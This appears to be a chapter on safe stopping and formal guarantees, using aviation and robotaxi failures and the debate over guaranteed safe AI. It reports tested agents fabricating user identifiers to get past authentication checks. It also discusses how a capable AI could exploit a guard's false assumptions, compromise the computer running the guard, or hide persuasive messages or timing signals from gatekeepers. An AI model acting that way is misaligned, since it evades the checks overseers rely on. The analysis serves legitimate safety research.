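At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a valid flight plan stopped the software that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers. The software had to find where the flight, from Los Angeles to Paris, would enter and leave UK airspace. It rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave the UK before entering it.

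The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, describes how the system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. A backup took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. NATS, which runs the system, maintains that the primary system had not failed but "had acted as programmed". That is true of the shutdown but not of the route calculation, because NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes and the manufacturer missed the relevant logic when it wrote the program.

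Stopping was safe at first. Controllers had four hours of stored flight plans, and the CAA's panel found no report of a safety incident caused by the failure. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change their speed, route or departure time. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. NATS therefore restricted traffic in steps. The limits did not apply to aircraft already in the air or from outside Europe and its neighbours.

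| Start of restriction | Permitted flights per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, but passengers faced disruption for days. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The system reached a safe state, but NATS could keep it safe only by grounding much of the traffic.

NATS argues that the software could not have set the one bad plan aside and carried on, because it had no way to determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and controllers need accurate data on every aircraft. This is a reasonable defence of stopping the primary system, but a weaker one of handing the same plan to the backup. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this. The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so every attempt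 to reconnect the system failed in the same way. NATS's engineers did not call Frequentis Comsoft until four hours after the failure. The company estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes.

### A car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, or about 8 m/s. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieces together the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned:

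| Time after impact (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, and the car enters a degraded mode that slows it down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. The software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

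In this case the system failed to recognise its safe state. Staying where it was would have been safest, but it did so for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would remain stationary.

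Koopman thinks a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. The car entered the degraded mode only because a wheel was slipping, and this may have saved the pedestrian from being dragged up to 100 feet.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

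Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for a reply blocked the road.

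*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some of the cars held up emergency crews and public transport. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes an emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

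Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take 30 s to answer a request and can together answer 2,400 an hour. If each car asks for help after every half-hour of driving, there are about 2,000 requests an hour and the workers keep up. Now suppose dark traffic signals make each car ask after every ten minutes of driving. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, because 400 cars asking six times an hour make 2,400 requests, which is all the workers can answer. The other 600 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 15 minutes for an answer.

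Stopping and asking was a sensible fallback for one car but not a safe state for the fleet, because many cars stopped at once and shared one pool of workers. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure". Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

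A stop can also fail if the system runs out of power while waiting. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked California for tougher rules on driverless cars during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

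### AI agents stopped halfway

Software can usually stop without causing a collision, but it may leave a task half done. Suppose an AI agent has to move a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old ticket and then tries to buy a new one, but the fare has risen above the guard's spending limit. The guard correctly enforces the limit by blocking the purchase, which leaves the traveller without a ticket.

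Databases avoid this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something fails halfway, the database restores the earlier values. An agent's steps often run on the systems of different companies, which don't share such a mechanism. The agent then needs a separate action to compensate for each completed step, such as refunding a payment. Some steps, like sending an e-mail, cannot be undone.

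The order of the steps therefore matters. If the agent buys a refundable new ticket before cancelling the old one, a stop in between leaves the traveller with two tickets, which is easier to fix than having none. A guard could enforce this order using the idea behind the braking test. It would permit a step only if the agent could still finish or undo the task afterwards, using steps the guard would also permit. The guard would then not let the agent cancel the old ticket before the new one was secure.

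Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Dantas and colleagues tested agents on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out customers' transactions by calling software tools and have to follow written procedures. An enforcement system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the verifier tax. When the system blocked one unsafe route, the agents looked for another, and some made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

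The two percentages are compatible because one is the share of unsafe attempts blocked and the other is the share of tasks completed safely. If a system has a 94% chance of blocking each unsafe attempt, independently of the others, an agent that makes 11 attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through. A task also counts as a failure if the agent does nothing unsafe but never finishes. The 5% alone is not enough to tell how much the blocking reduced safe completion, since that depends on how many tasks the same agents would complete safely without it.

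The only evidence for the verifier tax is one study on one benchmark. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at moderate risk of bias and want others to replicate it. They use GRADE, a standard scale for the certainty of evidence, and give seven of their nine main claims its lowest rating, Very Low. This rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Another result in the same survey suggests that, in some settings, rules can be enforced without reducing useful work. A system called Agent-C makes the model replace a forbidden tool call with a permitted one, rather than just refusing the call. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the model's score for useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C replaces single actions, so it may not fix a plan that needs several different steps.

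### Alternatives to a full stop

Engineers have at least five other options. A proof of safety can cover each of them, but only under further conditions.

| Option | What a proof needs |
|---|---|
| Degraded operation | A theorem for each reduced mode, and a proof that every switch leads to a state the theorem covers |
| Fallback with different software and sensors | A separate proof for the fallback, with assumptions that still hold after the main system fails |
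| Reversible actions | An undo for each action that works in every state that may follow, and a deadline for using it |
| Staged shutdown | A proof that each stage leaves enough time and room for the next |
| Human takeover | A safe way to wait, and an assumption about how soon and how reliably somebody responds |

Degraded operation keeps part of the service going. Suppose the car's long-range sensor fails and the remaining one detects obstacles accurately but only within 10 m. At 11.8 m/s (about 42 km/h), the guard's threshold is 1.2 + 8.7 = 9.9 m, so the car can drive to a garage at that speed. The braking theorem also covers the slowdown from 20 m/s, because the car keeps enough room to stop throughout. The theorem would not cover a child who runs into the road 5 m ahead, because it assumes that obstacles do not move.

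NATS's traffic limits were also a form of degraded operation, and more staff could have made them less severe. NATS estimated that restoring 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year. The software had run for nearly five years before it failed, and over five years the extra staff would have cost about £54 million, less than the failure probably cost. The CAA's panel nevertheless accepted NATS's view that the expense was disproportionate. NATS had also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The cost argument alone looks weaker than the panel judged, although NATS would have had to pay the staff, while airlines and passengers bore most of the losses.

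A fallback that differs from the main system protects against errors that identical copies would share. NATS uses different software in its main and backup systems for radio and radar, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that did so for flight plans. Developing a second program and checking its safety is expensive. Even a separately written program may repeat the original's mistakes, as "Redundant sensors and the faults they share" explains. A simpler fallback may be a better choice than one that is only different. For example, a backup unit on Ariane 5 without the alignment function could not have failed in the same calculation.

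Making actions reversible is more practical in software than in vehicles. A guard might hold each payment for an hour before releasing it, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The proof then has to cover what other people and programs do in the meantime. Restoring a file is harder if somebody has since created another with the same name, and a refund may fail if the recipient has already spent the money.

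In a staged shutdown, the guard brakes gently at first and keeps full braking in reserve. If the front car in the rear-collision example brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 8, and the driver behind still reacts after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 3.3 m. If an obstacle appears, the guard brakes fully when its usual test requires it. The original proof still applies, because a gently braking car covers less distance in each cycle than one that holds its speed. But stopping from 20 m/s this way takes 40 m, so it suits a failed checksum on a clear road better than an obstacle 27 m ahead. If the distance sensor may be faulty, its readings cannot confirm that 40 m of road is clear.

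Human takeover is the hardest of the five to include in a proof, because nobody can prove that a person will respond in time. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 s, but the car had begun to move again less than 2 s after the impact. In San Francisco's power cut, even an emergency dispatcher could not reach Waymo for 53 minutes. Engineers can measure response times and use an upper limit as a domain assumption, but the measurements must include days when every machine needs help at once. The machine also needs something safe to do if no one answers.

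## How much assurance a conditional guarantee gives

The proof assumes a limit on how long remote staff take to answer, in addition to its assumptions about the brakes, sensors, stored constants and processor. If engineers can estimate how often each assumption is false, they can calculate how much protection the proof gives on a real road.

### Adding up the assumptions

Suppose a proof shows that no harm can occur while assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold. Harm then requires at least one false assumption, so

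P(harm) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false)

The assumptions don't have to be independent, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. If each of ten assumptions has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of being false in a given hour, the probability of harm in that hour is at most 10⁻³. For a car driven 400 hours a year, this bound allows a crash every two and a half years. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a million times less often. To meet that target using this bound, each of the ten assumptions would have to fail no more than once in 10 billion hours.

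The true crash rate may be far below the bound, because a car with weak brakes usually still has room to stop. But the proof can't be used to calculate how far below, because it doesn't cover what happens once an assumption is false. The bound is also too high when assumptions fail from a common cause. If all ten always failed together, the probability of harm would be at most 10⁻⁴. With redundant sensors, however, common causes make harm more likely, because several sensors must fail at once to cause it.

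How long a failure lasts matters as much as how often failures occur. If tyres become too worn once in 10,000 hours and nobody notices for 100 hours, the assumption about braking is false about 1% of the time. Checking the tyres every 10 hours would reduce this to about 0.1% or less.

Other assumptions, such as the assumption that the requirement covers every serious harm, are either wrong from the start or never wrong. Engineers can only judge how likely such an assumption is to be wrong. If they put that chance at one in 1,000, even a proof that limits the risk within the model to one in a billion supports an overall limit of only about one in 1,000.

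### What testing can add

Engineers could try to measure the crash rate directly. If crashes happen randomly at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of driving t hours without one is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without a crash, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/t. The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would need to drive without a crash.

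| Rate to be supported (per hour) | Hours without failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 4 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 7,500 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 75,000 years |

Testing can thus support a rate of 10⁻⁴ for one assumption within a month. Being 95% confident about all ten takes about seven weeks, because each extra estimate is another chance to be wrong. Testing cannot support rates of 10⁻⁹, with or without a proof. Engineers can claim such rates only by relying on further assumptions, such as that two parts fail independently, and these assumptions need evidence too.

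### What the proof still buys

If a car has been proved not to crash as long as certain assumptions hold, a crash means that at least one of those assumptions was false. The list of assumptions is fairly short, so engineers know what to measure beforehand and investigators know where to look after a crash. Without a proof, the cause could be anything in the car, including any of the AI component's billions of weights.

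The proof also keeps some test results valid when the AI model changes. Suppose the developer replaces the model every month. Without a guard, a month of driving by the fleet supports a crash rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour at best, and testing must start over with the next model. With a guard that assumes nothing about the model, evidence about the brakes and sensors accumulates across models. After five years without a failure, the fleet would have driven 2 million hours, enough to support a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for each assumption.

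This works only if the new model doesn't change how often the assumptions fail. A model that drives faster in heavy rain will encounter weak braking more often. A model that gains something by getting past the guard is more worrying, because it may look for situations in which an assumption is false. Engineers then learn little from failure rates measured with a model that has no such incentive.

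### Smith's moonrise and Ladkin's reply

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people who assessed the alarm did not believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of the station's software would not have helped. Engineers base both the program and the specification on a model of the world, and a proof shows only that the two agree, so it would not reveal that the model had left out the moon.

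Smith would therefore replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". His example is a program that must split a number into two factors. A program proved correct may factor 14 into 1 and 14. If the specification then rules out 1 as a factor, the next program may answer −1 and −14. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on a model too. In Smith's view, people come to trust programs mostly by using them for a long time in the setting where they have to work, which nobody could do with a defence against nuclear missiles.

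Eleven years later, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objected in *Limiting Program Verification* to Smith's claim that every model distorts its subject. Ladkin points out that a description can leave things out and still be true. "My jacket is red" is true even though it omits the jacket's size. He also argues that if people could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. Since they can compare a model aircraft with a real one, they must have some other access to the world, and a specification can sometimes describe the world directly.

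Ladkin also shows how to write specifications for systems with unreliable parts. For people, the specification can make safety conditional on the operators following the procedure. For hardware, it can read "P, or the hardware has failed", where P is the property the system should have. If the system meets this specification and P is false, the hardware has failed, and the owner needs a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

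In the braking guard example, the statement "Full braking gives at least 8 m/s²" may be literally true, as Ladkin says, even though it omits nearly everything about the brakes. But only a measurement can show that it is true, which was Smith's point. Ladkin accepts that for systems such as missile warning, nobody may be able to establish precisely that the requirements match what people intended. His examples of systems that can be proved correct mostly do pure mathematics, so his reply gives little reassurance to anyone verifying a machine that acts in the world.

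### Fetzer and the ten computer scientists

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Communications of the ACM*. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects such as algorithms, from relative verification, which applies to physical computers. Relative verification is never conclusive, because we can learn what a physical thing will do only from experience.

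Ten computer scientists, among them Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They argued that he was attacking a straw man, because researchers had carefully described the limits of proofs and he cited nobody who claimed absolute certainty about a running program. Fetzer answered that work he had cited by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra contained the idea, if not the phrase. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees how a program will perform.

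By then the two sides mostly agreed about what a proof can do, but they still disagreed about whether anyone had promised more than that. The same question came up again with AI.

Fetzer gave the example of cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, and suggested that his critics ride along to verify each new program. An AI component that its developers keep retraining poses a similar problem. A guard avoids this problem because the proof covers a small program that stays the same.

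### The claim about AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably meets requirements set by people. They expect this to be feasible soon and call it "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", so arguments against a claim this strong address a position they actually hold.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal proofs will not protect against the AI threats that matter most, at least not in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that even a small modern model has far too many weights to reason about.

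Omohundro agrees about the weights. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he says his proposal relies on gatekeepers, strict guards that let an AI's solution affect the world only if the AI supplies a valid proof with it. He also says that Hatfield-Dodds has the argument backwards. He argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe and that powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses, not that proofs make safety easy.

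That is a good argument for proving software secure. It doesn't show that a system with a proof is safe, because a powerful AI could exploit a false assumption just as well as a bug.

Nora Ammann's post, on which Omohundro commented, is the fullest defence of guaranteed safe AI. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly work.

### Whether a conservative model is enough

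Dickson's main objection, which is close to Smith's, is that a proof covers a rough approximation of the world, and at best for a short time. His example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

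Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. For safety, everything in the model must be true, but the model can leave things out. In another comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both true and useful.

The reply works fairly well for brakes. A guard that assumes braking of 1 m/s² is right even on most ice, but its threshold at 20 m/s is 202 m, so a car whose sensors reach 200 m could never drive that fast. Assuming 4 m/s² covers the wet road in the earlier example and is still practical. Engineers can find this compromise because they can measure braking on many surfaces.

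Dickson also says that proofs about the world would need complete data on its starting state. He mentions that Google researchers needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. She is clearly right about this for many machines. The braking guard, for example, needs only the distance to within 5 m and the speed to within 1 m/s.

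Dickson takes the advocates' "guarantee" to promise a failure rate of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and guesswork, because one can also prove a limit on a probability, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a limit is useful, but it applies to the model. To get a figure for the real part, engineers still have to add the chance that the model is wrong.

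Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model fits the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. But people who list dangers can forget one without noticing, and attempting a proof can expose the omission. For example, the proof of the braking theorem fails if they forget to assume anything about the brakes. Attempting a proof cannot reveal a harm that the requirement omits, so engineers need to list dangers as well as attempt proofs.

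### Monitors and backups

Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a trustworthy backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional, because it checks some of the conditions, but the objection is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI". A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI thinks the approach is one imperfect layer of protection among several, and says that if so, the name is a misnomer.

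Having a backup also resolves the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. As with Simplex, engineers need to prove only that the backup could still take over after the next step or two. The braking proof covers a tenth of a second at a time, and induction extends it to the whole journey.

However, the backup must be able to undo or contain whatever has happened. A car can brake, but switching off an AI system today doesn't change the mind of someone it has persuaded to do something harmful next month, or contain a virus that has already left the laboratory. A monitor would need to raise the alarm before the message or the virus got out, when there may be nothing unusual to observe.

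### Biology

Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a provably safe machine is a DNA synthesiser, which produces DNA with any sequence a customer orders. Dickson interprets the proposal as proving that a sequence is harmless. He says that doing this for a new virus would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

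Omohundro replies that he never proposed this. In his proposal, a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, and the gatekeeper would only have to ensure that the machine makes nothing else. That theorem is feasible to prove, since it involves comparing an order with a list. But the proof leaves the biology to the board and assumes that the board is right about every sequence it approves. Even if it is, the requirement may be too weak, because a customer could order approved fragments and join them into something the board would have refused. The list also blocks every new sequence until the board has examined it, including those that researchers need for new medicines.

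Ammann suggests a test that could handle new viruses. To infect a person, a virus has to enter a human cell. The test would check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane, rather than a whole body. The test is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

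The error rate determines how conservative the test would be. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 on their surfaces, which makes 50,000 pairs. If the test wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, it will flag an average of five pairs per harmless virus and reject more than 99% of these viruses. Making the test less sensitive would help, but only until it began to miss dangerous pairs. The guarantee requires that the test never miss a dangerous pair, which needs a proven limit on the error in predictions about proteins.

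The requirement also doesn't rule out every kind of harm. A sequence that codes for a poison or a wheat disease could pass, and so could one that somebody inserts directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool, which Dickson mentions. Ammann says her wider plan, which adds a store of antibodies and a system to watch for outbreaks, is too hard for current capabilities. The conservative model makes the problem much smaller than Dickson assumed, but nobody has shown that it is small enough to solve.

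### Persuasion

Dickson's other test case is a chatbot that provably never misinforms. Its developers would not know who might read an answer or where it might be posted, so they could not tell whose mind to model. They would also struggle to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Yet she also recommends it for AI systems that have become unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology for this purpose.

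One partial answer in her post is to limit how much the AI can say. Suppose a task has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other exists. It can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice carries one bit of information, too little to hide a persuasive message in. If several solutions are acceptable, one can limit their number. For example, choosing among 1,024 schedules for a power grid conveys 10 bits.

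Ordinary conversation doesn't fit within such limits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a page of 3,000 characters holds about 3,000 bits. Nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive from a hostile and very capable system. Another commenter notes that the AI could also send bits by varying how long it takes to reply. The method could work for factorising numbers or scheduling power stations, but it rules out advice, teaching and most of what people now use AI for.

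Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields, which exclude natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that the work is important. He also doubts that people will settle for AI systems that only solve formal problems. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a short loop of code that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out.

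### Whether AI help comes in time

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the harder work of modelling and specification. He argued that expert-level AI would only add more experts to problems on which experts have already spent millions of hours, and that real help would require superintelligence, by which time it would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling too, with people checking the results.

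AI has advanced further at proofs than either Ammann or Dickson described. Ammann reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of a set of competition problems to 63% within a year. By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. AI systems are also getting better at writing specifications. The best now get most of them right for short programming tasks, which is more than Dickson's argument would suggest, but still too few for the specifications to be used unchecked. There is little comparable evidence on how well AI can model the physical world or people. An AI can draft the assumption that "full braking gives at least 8 m/s²", but somebody still has to test it by braking a car on a wet road.

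Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, and a chatbot's user cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These can tie a proof to a particular program, but the guarantee then also assumes that the hardware can be trusted.

### Demonstrations

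Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought the criticism premature, because the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was less than a year old and researchers had not promised major projects so soon. The field was small, with about 30 papers on formal methods in AI in 2023, up from about three in 2018, according to *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a background paper from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since funded work on a language for world models that should let modellers state known probabilities and leave unknown ones open.

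Most demonstrations as of late 2026 are of verified software, and the two sides disagree less about those. Ammann thinks that securing the software behind power, water and transport would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome this but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself, though it can be part of one. Some commenters see a closer connection to AI safety, since an AI company with insecure computers may have its most capable model stolen. Insecure computers also weaken a guard, because if the AI component can break into the computer that runs the guard, it can change b.
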